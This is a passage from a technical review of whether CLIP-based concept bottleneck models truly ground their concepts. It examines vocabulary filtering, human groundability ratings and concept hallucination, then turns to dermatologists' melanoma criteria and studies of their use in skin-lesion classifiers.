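V(c) computed on ImageNet's everyday photographs beat V(c) computed on skin images at four of the six sample sizes, and the COCO version matched or beat the skin-image version at three. Kim and colleagues welcome this because medical images are expensive to collect. But it also means that V(c) is probably separating visual from non-visual language in general, rather than testing whether a concept is visible in a lesion. Everyday photographs can show that CLIP's score for "dark brown" varies with the content of the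 image while its score for "considered to be low-risk" hardly does, but they can't show whether the "dark brown" score follows the pigment in a mole.

### The corrected predictions

Kim and colleagues show three lesions that LaBo misclassified and the version with V(c) classified correctly. One is the basal cell carcinoma described earlier. Another is a benign keratosis-like lesion that LaBo classified as a vascular lesion. LaBo's leading phrases for the correct class included "lesions may be associated with other health problems" and "fluid is clear". With V(c), the leading three were "waxy or crusted surface", "smooth, waxy surface" and "slightly rough surface".

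These phrases are all visual, which is an improvement because a doctor could look at the photograph and disagree with them. But the same explanation calls the surface both smooth and slightly rough, and the scores probably can't both be well grounded unless the lesion is smooth in one place and rough in another.

The third example is an ordinary mole, which LaBo also misclassified as a vascular lesion. The new leading phrases include "lighter or darker than the surrounding skin", which is true of almost any visible lesion. Another, "some nevi may also itch or bleed", mentions itching, which an image cannot show, and includes the name of the class, "nevi".

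The paper is also inconsistent about how it ranked the phrases. The text describes a ranking by each phrase's contribution to the class, but the figure's caption describes a ranking by the weights alone. If the caption is right, every mole would get the same three phrases whatever its photograph looked like, so the examples would describe the class rather than the image.

### Accuracy with vocabularies drawn from images

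He et al. compared V2C-CBM, which builds its vocabulary from common words and unlabelled photographs, with LaBo on ten datasets. With all the training data, V2C-CBM was more accurate on eight and less accurate on aircraft and flowers. Average accuracy was 85.6% for V2C-CBM, 85.2% for LaBo and 86.9% for a linear probe. On HAM10000, V2C-CBM scored 81.0% and LaBo 80.8%, a difference well within the spread between runs.

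With one labelled image per class, the order was reversed. V2C-CBM averaged 57.8% against 63.0% for LaBo, and it drew ahead only at eight images. He and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has a general description of each class, whereas a single photograph may not show the bird's black head. So when labels are scarce, knowing what a class usually looks like seems to help more than a purely visual list. However, Kim and colleagues found that the visual filter helped most with one image.

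He and colleagues also varied parts of the method:

- Using 200,000 unlabelled photographs for the filter instead of 1,000 raised accuracy on birds from 80.3% to 83.0% and on textures from 73.1% to about 78%.
- Allowing combinations such as "made of white fur" as well as single words raised accuracy on food from 92.0% to 92.8% with all the data, and from 52.3% to 58.6% with one labelled image per class.
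- Removing every word that can describe food cut accuracy on food from 58.6% to 29.7% with one labelled image per class.

None of these ablations keeps the word list and switches off only the visual filter. V2C-CBM differs from LaBo in the source of its phrases, their length and the filtering, so its results don't isolate the effect of removing non-visual phrases.

The test of removing the food words shows that class accuracy is a poor measure of grounding. With all the training data, the model still reached 86.3% accuracy on 101 dishes without those words. The scores evidently carried enough information to separate the dishes, but an explanation in the remaining words would have been useless.

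Gong and colleagues report the highest accuracy of the three groups. Their method, PCBM-ReD, averaged 87.0% on 11 datasets, compared with 85.7% for LaBo and 87.4% for a linear probe. On HAM10000, it scored 81.39%, the same as LaBo's original result. Without any labelled training images, it averaged 69.73%, compared with 69.69% for CLIP itself.

PCBM-ReD's accuracy is close to CLIP's, as expected, because it rebuilds each CLIP image vector from the vectors of a few phrases and classifies the result. High accuracy means that the rebuilding lost little information, but a phrase can help rebuild a vector without describing anything in the picture. A language model also rates each phrase on whether it describes something visible. This makes the list more readable, but the accuracy figures don't test that step separately.

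### Do people agree with CLIP's best matches?

Yang and colleagues came much closer to testing grounding by asking people to check LaBo's concepts against pictures. For each phrase, they took the ten images in the dataset with the highest CLIP scores and mixed in two control images. Annotators ticked every image that had a part or aspect the phrase described. The researchers defined the phrase's groundability as the share of the ten that annotators ticked. If circles and stripes both score highly for "usually round", the concept has low groundability, and its name misrepresents what the model computes.

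A companion measure, factuality, measures whether GPT-3's description fits the class. It uses ten images of the class the phrase belongs to instead of the ten best matches. In all, 477 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers took part, and the researchers discarded most answers that ticked a control image.

| Average over 11 datasets | LaBo's selection | Random selection from the same candidates |
|---|---|---|
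| Factuality | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| Groundability | 14.1% | 22.5% |

A groundability of 14.1% means that people accepted only one or two of the ten best matches for a typical phrase. Non-visual phrases explain very little of this low score, because they made up just 4.8% of LaBo's phrases. Even if they all had a groundability of zero, removing them would raise the average only to about 14.8%. The rest of the shortfall comes from phrases that a visual filter would keep.

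Compared with random selection, LaBo's selection procedure raised class accuracy from 59.2% to 63.0% with one labelled image per class and from 85.1% to 85.7% with all the data, but it lowered groundability by 8.4 points. Anyone who chose between the two vocabularies by accuracy would therefore pick the one whose words fit CLIP's matches less well.

Yang and colleagues suggest that their selection favours more varied and specific concepts, which are harder for CLIP to ground. Many of these concepts combine several properties. For example, one of LaBo's phrases for the eared grebe, a water bird, is "black body with a long, slender neck". A picture of a black bird with a short neck could score highly because it matches half of the phrase, but an annotator would be right to reject the phrase for that picture.

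Some of the low ratings have other causes. If a dataset contains only three pictures of birds with a certain marking, the phrase for that marking can't exceed 30%, however good the scores are. The tiny CIFAR pictures were also hard for people to judge, and LaBo's groundability on CIFAR-10 was only 5.7%. Neither cause explains the low average, since random selection was tested on the same pictures, though rare markings would lower its ratings less.

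The drop did not occur on the skin-lesion dataset HAM10000, where LaBo's groundability was 18.8%, compared with 17.2% for random selection. But more than four in five of the best matches still failed. The raters were also crowd workers, who may not know what a "pearly" surface looks like to a dermatologist.

### Scores for parts that are missing

People's ratings show that CLIP often matches a phrase to the wrong pictures, but they don't explain why. In *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025) tested one explanation, which they call concept hallucination. CLIP gives a concept a high score because the surroundings suggest it, even though the concept is absent from the image.

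They used only things that a camera can capture, such as wings, beaks and tails for birds, parts of objects for ImageNet, and arches, columns and domes for MonumAI, a collection of photographs of monuments. A visual filter would have no reason to remove any of these. For each test, they picked a concept that goes with one class but not with another and collected three sets of images:

- images of the first class in which the part is visible
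- images of the first class in which the part is missing, for example because it is outside the frame
- images of the second class, which never has the part

A well-grounded score should drop as soon as the part is missing, while a score that mainly reflects the class should stay the same until the class changes. The table gives average CLIP scores, multiplied by 100. The failure rate is how often the set without the part scored higher than the set with it.

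| Dataset | Part visible | Part missing, same class | Different class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| Birds | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

For birds, CLIP's score for a part predicted whether the part was present no better than chance. On ImageNet, the average score fell by 0.17 when the part was missing and by a further 4.36, about 25 times as much, when the class also changed. The score for "tail", for example, mostly measures whether the image shows a kind of animal that has a tail.

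This may also explain why Moayeri and colleagues got much better results in the attribute test described earlier. If the images without the attribute often came from other classes, a score that reflected only the class would still do well.

Kazmierczak and colleagues note that pictures with a missing part are often close-ups, which tend to get higher scores. The test therefore makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. It also covers only parts of objects, not colours or textures, so the failure rate for "dark brown patch" on a skin lesion could be quite different. Still, the bias from close-ups would have to be very large for the scores to count as well grounded.

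Ozdemir and colleagues report similar cases with their method for explaining CLIP's predictions. For a photograph that CLIP classified as "sea", the leading concepts included "a hammock" and "a paddleboard", which are visible things but were not in the picture. The method calculates a concept's contribution by multiplying its score for the image by its score for the class name, so the word "sea" alone raises the contribution of anything that people associate with the sea.

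Such a concept can still affect the prediction. When Ozdemir and colleagues removed the ten concepts that contributed most to each prediction, the predicted class changed for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% when they removed ten at random. So an explanation that mentions a hammock may accurately describe how the model made its prediction even if there is no hammock in the photograph.

### Where in the picture a concept activates

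One can also ask which region of the image a score comes from. CLIP's image encoder, in the version that Kazmierczak and colleagues used, cuts the picture into patches and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, components that gather information from the patches. The score for a phrase t is approximately a sum of contributions, one for each layer l, head h and patch i:

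$$\text{score}(x,t) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} A_{l,h,i}(t) + \varepsilon$$

Here ε stands for the small remaining terms. The contributions of one head, plotted by patch, show where in the image its part of the score comes from.

Kazmierczak and colleagues used these maps to separate the object from its context, in a method they call CHILI. They first smooth each map to remove isolated patches with extreme values, which carry little information about location. They then compare the maps with outlines that annotators have drawn around the concepts in training images. The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the map and the outline share divided by the area that either of them covers. Each head gets a weight

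$$w_{l,h} = \text{average of } \big(1 - e^{-\alpha\,\text{IoU}}\big)$$

where α sets how quickly the weight rises with overlap. A head whose map usually misses the concept gets a weight near 0. CHILI multiplies each head's contributions by its weight and adds them up to get a new score, which should depend more on the object and less on its surroundings.

The researchers then repeated the test with visible and missing parts. They measured the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the part scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

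| | MonumAI | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC, ordinary CLIP score | 0.550 | 0.495 | 0.485 |
| AUROC, CHILI | 0.587 | 0.596 | 0.533 |
| Class accuracy, ordinary CLIP score | 74.67% | 73.55% | 65.05% |
| Class accuracy, CHILI | 74.34% | 72.80% | 64.90% |

CHILI improves detection on all three datasets, but the score of 0.533 for birds is still close to guessing. It improves the maps only a little, raising the average IoU between map and outline on ImageNet's parts from 46.2% to 47.7%. CHILI weights whole heads, so a head that responds to both the part and its surroundings still keeps some of each.

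Class accuracy fell by less than one percentage point on every dataset. Kazmierczak and colleagues think that backgrounds help with classification, so a score that relies on them less loses useful clues. The loss seems acceptable given the better grounding, but a researcher who tuned a vocabulary for accuracy would have rejected the change.

Ozdemir and colleagues' own region test gave far better results. They divided each image into a grid of 49 patches and computed every concept's activation in each patch. They compared these activations with outlines of the birds in all the pictures of one species, the indigo bunting. They chose one concept that fits the species, "a blue-gray body", and one that doesn't, "a red face".

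| Measure | "a blue-gray body" | "a red face" |
|---|---|---|
| Most active patch lies on the bird | 96.7% of images | 1.7% of images |
| Share of activation that lies on the bird | 0.507 | 0.031 |
| IoU of the top 10% of patches with the bird | 0.423 | 0.019 |
| IoU of the top 20% of patches with the bird | 0.408 | 0.044 |

The strong result for the most active patch comes from an easy test. The outline covers the whole bird, so activation on the beak or a foot would count as a success for "a blue-gray body". A score that only reflected whether the bird was an indigo bunting could also pass, because it would be high on the bird for a phrase that fits the species and near zero for one that doesn't. Yet about half of the activation for the correct phrase lay outside the bird.

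A harder version of the test would apply Kazmierczak and colleagues' design to photos of buntings whose bodies are hidden behind leaves, and check whether the score for "a blue-gray body" falls. One species and two concepts are also too few to support a general claim about grounding.

### Isolating the effect of the filter

In LaBo, with or without V(c), and in V2C-CBM, a concept's cosine score depends only on the image and the phrase, because CLIP doesn't change. Deleting "may require surgery" from the vocabulary therefore leaves the score for "dark brown patch" the same. If that score came from the surrounding skin before the filtering, it still does afterwards. The filter can improve a vocabulary's average grounding by removing the worst-grounded phrases, but it can't improve the grounding of any phrase that stays.

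(PCBM-ReD is different, because the amount of each phrase in the rebuilt vector depends on which other phrases are available. Removing one can change the scores of the others, for better or worse.)

Removing the non-visual phrases does change the last layer, because training shifts their weight to the remaining phrases. If the score for a phrase about treatment was tracking wrinkled skin around a lesion, the model may now use "rough surface" for the same purpose. The explanation would then be more plausible but no more accurate. The filter could even make a bad explanation harder to catch, since a reader can tell at once that a photograph doesn't show the need for surgery but would have to examine the lesion to notice that its surface isn't rough.

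To find out how often this happens, one could train the same classifier twice on the same images, using equally long vocabularies from the same candidates but applying the visual filter to only one, and then compare where the leading concepts activate or how much their scores fall when the named feature is edited out of the image. Kim and colleagues compared vocabularies with and without V(c), but measured only class accuracy and showed a few examples. Kazmierczak and colleagues measured localisation, but all their concepts were already visible, so they did not test the effect of adding or removing a filter.

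## Do dermatologists' concepts make melanoma explanations more accurate?

Dermatologists' vocabulary for judging moles avoids many of the problems of concept lists written by a language model. Its terms describe things a trained doctor can see, and researchers have compared them with biopsy results for decades. In tests with CLIP, these terms often give higher class accuracy than plain disease names, though training on labelled lesions usually raises accuracy more. There is much less evidence about concept accuracy, such as whether a lesion has an "atypical pigment network" when the model predicts one.

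### What dermatologists look for

The ABCD rule began as a guide for examining skin with the naked eye. The letters stand for asymmetry (one half doesn't match the other), border (ragged or blurred), colour (several shades) and diameter (more than about 6 millimetres). Doctors later added E for evolution, because a changing mole is more worrying than a stable one. A single photograph can't show evolution, and it shows diameter only if it includes something for scale.

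Specialists also use a dermatoscope, a lit magnifier that reveals structures beneath the skin's surface. In the dermoscopic version of the rule, D stands for these structures instead of diameter, and the doctor calculates a total:

$$\text{total} = 1.3A + 0.1B + 0.5C + 0.5D$$

A is the number of axes along which the lesion is asymmetric (0 to 2), B is the number of eighths of the border where the colour stops abruptly (0 to 8), C is the number of colours (1 to 6), and D is the number of different structures (1 to 5). A weighted total above 5.45 suggests melanoma. A lesion with two axes of asymmetry, four abrupt border segments, four colours and three structures gets (1.3 × 2) + (0.1 × 4) + (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × 3) = 6.5.

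The seven-point checklist gives two points for each of three major signs and one point for each of four minor signs. Three points or more suggest melanoma, so a blue-white veil with irregular streaks is enough. The table lists the signs and, for five of them, how many images show each in the PH2 and Derm7pt datasets. The counts and most of the definitions come from *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (Lucieri, Malik and colleagues, 2020).

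| Sign | What it looks like | Points | PH2 (200 images) | Derm7pt (823 images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atypical pigment network | A grid of brown lines with uneven colour, thickness and spacing | 2 | 116 | 216 |
| Blue-white veil | A structureless blue area under a whitish haze | 2 | 36 | 182 |
| Atypical vascular pattern | Irregular lines or dots formed by blood vessels | 2 | – | – |
| Irregular streaks | Brown-black lines at the edge, unevenly distributed | 1 | 30 (any streaks) | 237 |
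| Irregular dots and globules | Small dark spots or larger round clumps, unevenly distributed | 1 | 59 | 390 |
| Irregular pigmentation | Dark, structureless patches, unevenly distributed | 1 | – | – |
| Regression structures | Areas whiter than normal skin, or fine grey-blue dots | 1 | 25 | 233 |

Several of these signs have a harmless counterpart. A typical pigment network, with even lines and spacing, suggests an ordinary mole, as do regular streaks and regular dots. A scoring model that detects a network but can't judge its regularity is therefore of little use.

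No single sign is enough to diagnose melanoma. PH2 contains only 40 melanomas, so at least 76 of its 116 images with an atypical network show moles. Both rules therefore add up weighted signs and compare the total with a threshold. They are small linear models whose concept scores the doctor assigns by eye.

### Who labelled the images

Dermatologists at a Portuguese hospital annotated PH2, which contains 80 common moles, 80 atypical moles and 40 melanomas. They recorded each lesion's diagnosis, colours and symmetry, and most of the structures in the table. Derm7pt has 1,011 cases, each with an ordinary photograph and a dermoscopic image. Its labels for the seven-point checklist come from a teaching atlas of dermoscopy compiled by specialists. Most studies use only the cases that are melanomas or moles, about 825 in total.

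SkinCon, which Roxana Daneshjou and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers skin disease more generally. Dermatologists labelled 3,230 clinical photographs with 48 concepts, such as "plaque", "scale" and "erosion", and used the same concepts for 656 images from a second collection that includes many skin tones. These photographs don't show the fine structures visible through a dermatoscope, so SkinCon is less useful for testing a phrase like "atypical pigment network".

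HAM10000 is much larger than any of these, but it originally came with diagnoses and no concept labels. Lucieri and colleagues note that doctors often disagree about which signs a lesion shows and where, so even a perfect model's concept scores would sometimes differ from the annotator's labels.

### Disease names, expert concepts and ChatGPT's descriptions

The most direct test of the dermatologists' vocabulary comes from Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2023), in *Towards Concept-Based Interpretability of Skin Lesion Diagnosis Using Vision-Language Models*. They compared three ways of detecting melanoma with CLIP:

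- **Disease names.** They compared the image with the name of each disease and chose the best match.
- **Expert concepts.** They scored the image for each dermoscopic concept on a list chosen by experts, multiplied each score by a weight, and added up the results.
- **ChatGPT's descriptions.** They asked ChatGPT which phrases best describe a skin image containing each concept, got five phrases per concept, and averaged the five scores. The rest worked as for expert concepts.

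They tested each version with the original CLIP and with an added embedding layer made of two matrices, W_I for image vectors and W_T for text vectors. They kept CLIP fixed and trained only these matrices, using lesions with known diagnoses. Training increased the cosine similarity between an image and the name of its disease and reduced it for the other names.

With E(x) for the vector of image x and T(c) for the vector of concept c, as before, the expert-concept version computes

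$$M(x) = \sum_c w_c \cos\big(W_I E(x),\, W_T T(c)\big)$$

and predicts melanoma if M(x) is at least t. The researchers tuned the threshold t on validation images. They took the weights w_c from a linear melanoma model that another group had trained for MONET, a relative of CLIP for dermatology. The decision rule has the same form as the dermatologists' checklists, but the weights come from data.

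They used three datasets. PH2 was so small that they split it into five parts and tested on each in turn, with 6 to 12 melanomas among the 40 images in each part. Derm7pt had 346 training images and 320 test images, 101 of them melanomas. ISIC 2018, a competition dataset, used the 10,015 images of HAM10000 for training and validation and had a separate test set of 1,511 images, 171 of them melanomas. In all three datasets, they kept only the lesion in each image so that artefacts on the surrounding skin couldn't influence the scores.

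The results are in balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity (the share of melanomas the model detects) and specificity (the share of other lesions it correctly classifies as not melanoma). On ISIC 2018, a model that never predicted melanoma would be right 88.7% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%. The table gives averages over several versions of CLIP, with standard deviations.

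| Text compared with the image | Derm7pt, original CLIP | Derm7pt, with layer | ISIC 2018, original CLIP | ISIC 2018, with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 61.3 ± 2.4 | 75.0 ± 2.5 | 54.1 ± 5.0 | 63.2 ± 1.4 |
| Expert concepts | 65.4 ± 2.6 | 75.4 ± 2.3 | 60.6 ± 3.0 | 70.4 ± 3.0 |
| ChatGPT's descriptions | 64.1 ± 6.3 | 74.9 ± 2.6 | 61.2 ± 3.2 | 69.9 ± 3.2 |

Using expert concepts instead of disease names raised balanced accuracy on Derm7pt by 4.1 points with the original CLIP, but by only 0.4 points with the layer. On ISIC 2018, the gain was 6.5 points without the layer and 7.2 with it. The layer added between 8.7 and 13.7 points, whichever text the researchers used. With the layer, three versions of CLIP came close to MONET on ISIC 2018 after training on only 40 to 60 labelled images.

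Even the smaller gain from the concepts isn't due to the words alone. The concept version also uses weights learned from labelled lesions and a threshold tuned on validation images, which the disease-name version lacks. On ISIC 2018, the disease-name version predicts melanoma only when "melanoma" scores higher than six other names, so it can easily miss melanomas. A fairer comparison would have tuned a threshold for the disease names too, or applied the same learned weighting to a list of irrelevant phrases.

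ChatGPT's descriptions performed about as well as the concepts they describe. Patrício and colleagues write in their introduction that detailed descriptions lead to lower accuracy, but their results don't support such a strong statement. The averages differ by at most 1.3 points, and on Derm7pt the descriptions did slightly better for four of the seven models. On PH2, the descriptions did better with one version of CLIP and the concepts alone did better with another. In their conclusion, they claim only that the descriptions brought no statistically significant improvement.

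### What the layer does to the concept scores

The embedding layer improves class accuracy, but it could make the concept scores less meaningful. Its training text consists only of disease names. On Derm7pt, W_T learns from two names, melanoma and the ordinary mole, and the researchers then apply it to phrases like "blue-white veil". No training step raises an image's score for a veil because the image shows one.

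Suppose training succeeded perfectly, so that the vectors of all melanoma images pointed in the same direction as "melanoma", and those of all mole images in the same direction as "mole". All melanomas would then share one score for the phrase "blue-white veil", and all moles would share another. Every diagnosis would be right, but all melanomas would get the same explanation, whether or not they had a veil.

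The real layer is far from perfect, so its scores still vary between melanomas. But training pushes it towards giving every melanoma the same scores, which is a form of information leakage. A rise in class accuracy from 65.4% to 75.4% is therefore not evidence that the model recognises veils or networks any better.

Patrício and colleagues could have checked this, since PH2 and Derm7pt both have concept labels, but they report no concept accuracy. The main paper shows two examples, one melanoma and one other lesion, and in both the contributions agree with the diagnosis. They would also agree if the scores simply reflected the diagnosis.

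### The same comparison on other images

In *Skin Lesion Phenotyping via Nested Multi-modal Contrastive Learning*, Christopoulos, Spanos and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison as a baseline for their own method. They adapted one version of CLIP on SLICE-3D, a collection of 401,059 small crops from whole-body photographs, 99.9% of which show benign lesions. They then tested how well it separated melanoma from everything else on PAD-UFES-20 (smartphone photographs), HIBA (a mixed collection from Argentina) and HAM10000.

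The table gives balanced accuracy in percent, with the AUROC in brackets. Unlike balanced accuracy, the AUROC doesn't depend on the classification threshold.

| Text compared with the image | PAD-UFES-20 | HIBA | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease names | 51.3 (0.422) | 54.8 (0.502) | 58.6 (0.595) |
| Expert concepts | 69.6 (0.778) | 61.3 (0.659) | 58.8 (0.565) |
| ChatGPT's descriptions | 57.3 (0.599) | 61.7 (0.638) | 57.6 (0.581) |

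The 18-point gain on PAD-UFES-20 rests on very few melanomas. The paper's balanced accuracy, plain accuracy and F1 score (a combination of sensitivity and the share of alarms that are correct) are consistent with a test set of 230 photographs, only five of them showing melanomas. If so, using disease names caught four of the five melanomas but raised 174 false alarms, while using concepts caught three and raised 47. Catching or missing one more melanoma would change the balanced accuracy by 10 points.

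HIBA provides better evidence. The same arithmetic gives 26 melanomas among 162 test images. With disease names, the classifier detected 9 of them and raised 34 false alarms. With concepts, it detected 21 and raised 79. Some of this difference arises because the classifier predicted melanoma more often with concepts, which is why accuracy fell from 68.5% to 48.2%. But the AUROC rose from chance level to 0.659, so the concepts also improved the ranking of the lesions.

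The advantage disappeared on HAM10000, which has by far the most melanomas of the three datasets. Balanced accuracy rose by only 0.2 points and the AUROC fell. It isn't clear why, since the original CLIP did gain from concepts on ISIC 2018. Christopoulos and colleagues adapted their model on a very different kind of image. They also tested a single version of CLIP, whereas the earlier figures are averages over versions whose scores differed by several points.

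None of the three variants performed well enough for clinical use. Christopoulos and colleagues' method reached an AUROC of 0.892 on HAM10000. It also uses patient records during training and trains its last layer on labelled images from the target dataset, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the vocabulary.

### A language model in place of learned weights

If an expert vocabulary carries medical meaning, a system that can interpret the words should be able to diagnose from them without learning a weight for each concept. Patrício, Teixeira and Neves (2024) tried this in *A Two-Step Concept-Based Approach for Enhanced Interpretability and Trust*. First, a model scores the image for each concept, and a threshold turns the scores into a list of the concepts present. Then a language model receives this list in a prompt and chooses between "nevus" (a mole) and "melanoma".

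A doctor can correct the list by editing plain text, which is easier than adjusting a score. The researchers also tried adding worked examples to the prompt, giving the language model the concepts and diagnoses of training images that resembled the new one.

The table compares language models with a linear classifier trained on concept scores from the same scoring model. ExpLICD is a scoring model trained on dermoscopic images with diagnostic criteria, and the "2023 model" is CLIP with the embedding layer from the earlier study. Mistral is a general language model, and MMed is a medical one. The figures are balanced accuracy in percent, with no worked examples given to the language models.

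| Scoring model | Diagnosis by | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpLICD | Linear classifier | 77.5 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| ExpLICD | Mistral | 77.4 | 79.1 | 75.5 |
| ExpLICD | MMed | 78.1 | 78.6 | 76.0 |
| MONET | Linear classifier | 84.1 | 73.1 | 56.0 |
| MONET | Mistral | 67.2 | 67.9 | 53.5 |
| MONET | MMed | 64.3 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
| 2023 model | Linear classifier | 61.4 | 70.2 | 74.0 |
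| 2023 model | Mistral | 43.6 | 55.4 | 50.0 |
| 2023 model | MMed | 51.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 |

The language models matched or beat the linear classifier with ExpLICD, but did much worse on every dataset with the 2023 model. A linear classifier can use a score even if it doesn't measure the concept it is named after. If the score for "regular dots" is higher for melanomas, the classifier gives it a positive weight and still gets the right answer. A language model is given only the words, so it makes mistakes when the scores don't measure what the words describe. Some of the gap may also come from the threshold, which discards the difference between a strong score and a weak one.

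On Derm7pt, the 2023 model reached 77.6% by matching images with disease names, so it had evidently learned to recognise the disease. But its concepts gave 70.2% with a linear classifier and close to chance with the language models. This fits the worry that training a layer on disease names does little to make the concepts meaningful. With the same concept lists, Mistral detected 99% of the melanomas on Derm7pt but correctly ruled out melanoma in only 12% of the moles, and MMed did almost exactly the reverse.

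Patrício and colleagues report that their approach outperforms an ordinary concept bottleneck model on all three datasets, but some of the margin comes from an error or an unexplained choice in the baseline's figures. On Derm7pt, they give the baseline a balanced accuracy of 77.6%, although the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is how balanced accuracy is defined, is 79.4%. Using 79.4%, their best result without worked examples is 0.3 points lower than the baseline, and their best with them, 79.8%, is 0.4 points higher. On HAM10000, the same recalculation reduces the largest gain from 5.2 to 3.5 points. The clear improvement is on PH2, where worked examples raised the result to 85.1%, compared with 70.1% for the baseline.

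The approach also still depends partly on training. The second step requires none, but ExpLICD learned from dermoscopic images and from criteria written for each disease. Those criteria can make its concepts resemble summaries of the diagnosis. In the published example prompt, a mole has a "smooth" texture but is also "raised with possible central ulceration". The description of the new lesion repeats that of one of the worked examples word for word, so it looks more like a stock description of moles than a report on one lesion.

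### Correct concepts and correct weights

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to separating the effect of the concept vocabulary from that of the weights. The researchers replaced the concepts MONET had predicted with those annotators had recorded, then asked the language models for a new diagnosis.

| Language model | Concepts | PH2 | Derm7pt | HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMed | Predicted | 64.3 | 60.5 | 61.0 |
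| MMed | Annotated | 75.3 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
| Mistral | Predicted | 67.2 | 67.9 | 53.5 |
| Mistral | Annotated | 73.4 | 72.6 | 58.0 |

Using annotated concepts instead of predicted ones raised MMed's score by 11 to 21 points. The dermatologists' vocabulary therefore contains enough information for a fairly good diagnosis, and wrong concept predictions were limiting the system. The paper lists the models' concepts separately from the datasets' annotated ones, so part of the gain may come from a change in vocabulary. The gain is still the best evidence here that concept accuracy matters for class accuracy, although the paper doesn't measure concept accuracy.

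On HAM10000, both language models received the correct, annotated concepts, yet MMed reached 80.0% and Mistral only 58.0%. This 22-point difference comes entirely from how the two models inferred a diagnosis from the concepts. It is three times the largest gain that Patrício and colleagues found in 2023 from replacing disease names with expert concepts.

A better vocabulary raises the maximum accuracy a system can reach, but the system reaches it only if it scores the concepts correctly and weights them well. Dermatologists' rules supply both the concepts and the weights. Patrício and colleagues adopted the concepts, but took the weights from a trained model in one study and left the weighting to a language model in the other. Neither study tested the seven-point checklist with its original points. That test would have shown how well the dermatologists' rule works when a model scores the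 concepts instead of a doctor.

### Concepts inside an ordinary skin classifier

A hospital may already have a good classifier that was trained without concepts. Lucieri and colleagues examined whether such a classifier still encodes the dermatologists' concepts. They used a network from a Brazilian laboratory that distinguishes moles, melanomas and seborrheic keratoses, which are harmless growths.

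Lucieri and colleagues used concept activation vectors, a method that separates images with a concept from images without it. Everyday photographs can't illustrate a blue-white veil, so they used whole lesion images from PH2 and Derm7pt, sorted by their annotations. They repeated the training 20 times for each concept and, for comparison, computed 50 vectors from images with random labels.

On Derm7pt, the neural network's activations separated every concept better than the random baseline did. On PH2, many concepts scored close to the baseline, probably because there were so few examples. The concepts' influence on the predicted class also matched the textbooks. Moving the activations towards a typical pigment network or regular dots raised the output for moles, while moving them towards an atypical pigment network, irregular streaks, regression structures or a blue-white veil lowered it.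 These effects were reversed for melanoma.

Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses these concepts much as dermatologists do, but a simpler explanation for much of the pattern is that the concepts are correlated with the diagnosis. Images with a blue-white veil are more often melanomas, so a direction that separates images with a veil from those without will also partly separate melanomas from moles. Moving in that direction would then favour melanoma even if the network didn't encode veils at all. The random labels don't control for this, because they are unrelated to the diagnosis.

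The results for seborrheic keratosis make it more plausible that the vectors mostly meant "not an ordinary mole", because nearly all the concepts that counted towards melanoma also counted towards keratosis. But Lucieri and colleagues point out that keratoses can show dots, blue-grey areas and network-like structures, so the concepts may really be present. Computing the vectors from melanomas alone, some with a veil and some without, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

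The study also predates the text-based methods and needed annotated images for every concept. Its main contribution to choosing a vocabulary is a check that doesn't depend on CLIP. If a network's activations can't separate lesions with regular streaks from lesions with irregular streaks, an explanation that uses these terms probably can't be faithful to that network.

### Plain adjectives instead of medical terms

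In *Representing visual classification as a linear combination of words*, Agarwal, Semenov and Lotter (2023) tried to describe a melanoma classifier without medical terms. They asked ChatGPT for general visual properties and opposite adjectives for each, then picked 14 words, including "light" and "dark", "round" and "pointed", "smooth" and "coarse", and "symmetric" and "asymmetric".

They first trained a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors, using 489 melanomas and 978 benign lesions. It was 76.5% accurate on new images. The classifier consists of a vector of weights, β, and they looked for the combination of word vectors closest to it:

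$$\beta \approx \sum_{j=1}^{14} a_j\, T(t_j)$$

Each word has a coefficient, and a positive coefficient means that the word points towards melanoma. The words with the largest positive coefficients were "low contrast" and "coarse", while "smooth" and "round" pointed most strongly to benign lesions. This partly agrees with the ABCD rule, which counts an irregular border as a sign of melanoma. The researchers suggest that "low contrast" reflects a blurred edge between the lesion and the skin. But "asymmetric" pointed towards benign lesions, which contradicts the rule, because it counts asymmetry as a sign of melanoma.

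These adjectives are also a poor explanation of the classifier, which evidently relies on much that they don't express. The cosine between β and its reconstruction was only 0.10. For a least-squares fit like this one, the square of the cosine is the share of β's squared length that the words account for, which is 1%. CLIP's vectors commonly have 512 dimensions, and 14 random directions in that space would account for 2.7% on average.

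The words were still useful to people. Agarwal and colleagues asked 12 people without medical training to classify 50 lesions, half of them melanomas, before and after reading the top three words for each class. Average accuracy rose from 52.2% to 62.0%, though the 95% confidence interval for the gain ran from 0.6 to 19.1 points. Nine of the 12 people improved. Accuracy hardly changed within each session, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the gain.

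A similar group given the ABCD rule would have shown whether experts' terms help people more than plain adjectives do. Without one, the study supports only the conclusion that a few ordinary words can carry some diagnostic information, even when they describe almost nothing about how the classifier works.

### Showing where a concept is

Some recent models mark where in the image they detect each concept, so a dermatologist can check the location. *ViConEx-Med* (Patrício, Teixeira and Neves, 2025) gives each concept its own learned vector, which gathers information from patches of the image. The patches that contribute most form a map of the concept. The model learns only from labels for whole images, such as "contains blue-grey", and needs no outlines of the concepts.

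Patrício and colleagues' model learns without diagnoses and doesn't produce one, so training aims for accurate concepts and doesn't push each concept score towards becoming a second melanoma score. They intend the model for sorting lesions before a doctor sees them, and report that it detects and localises concepts better than earlier concept-based models.

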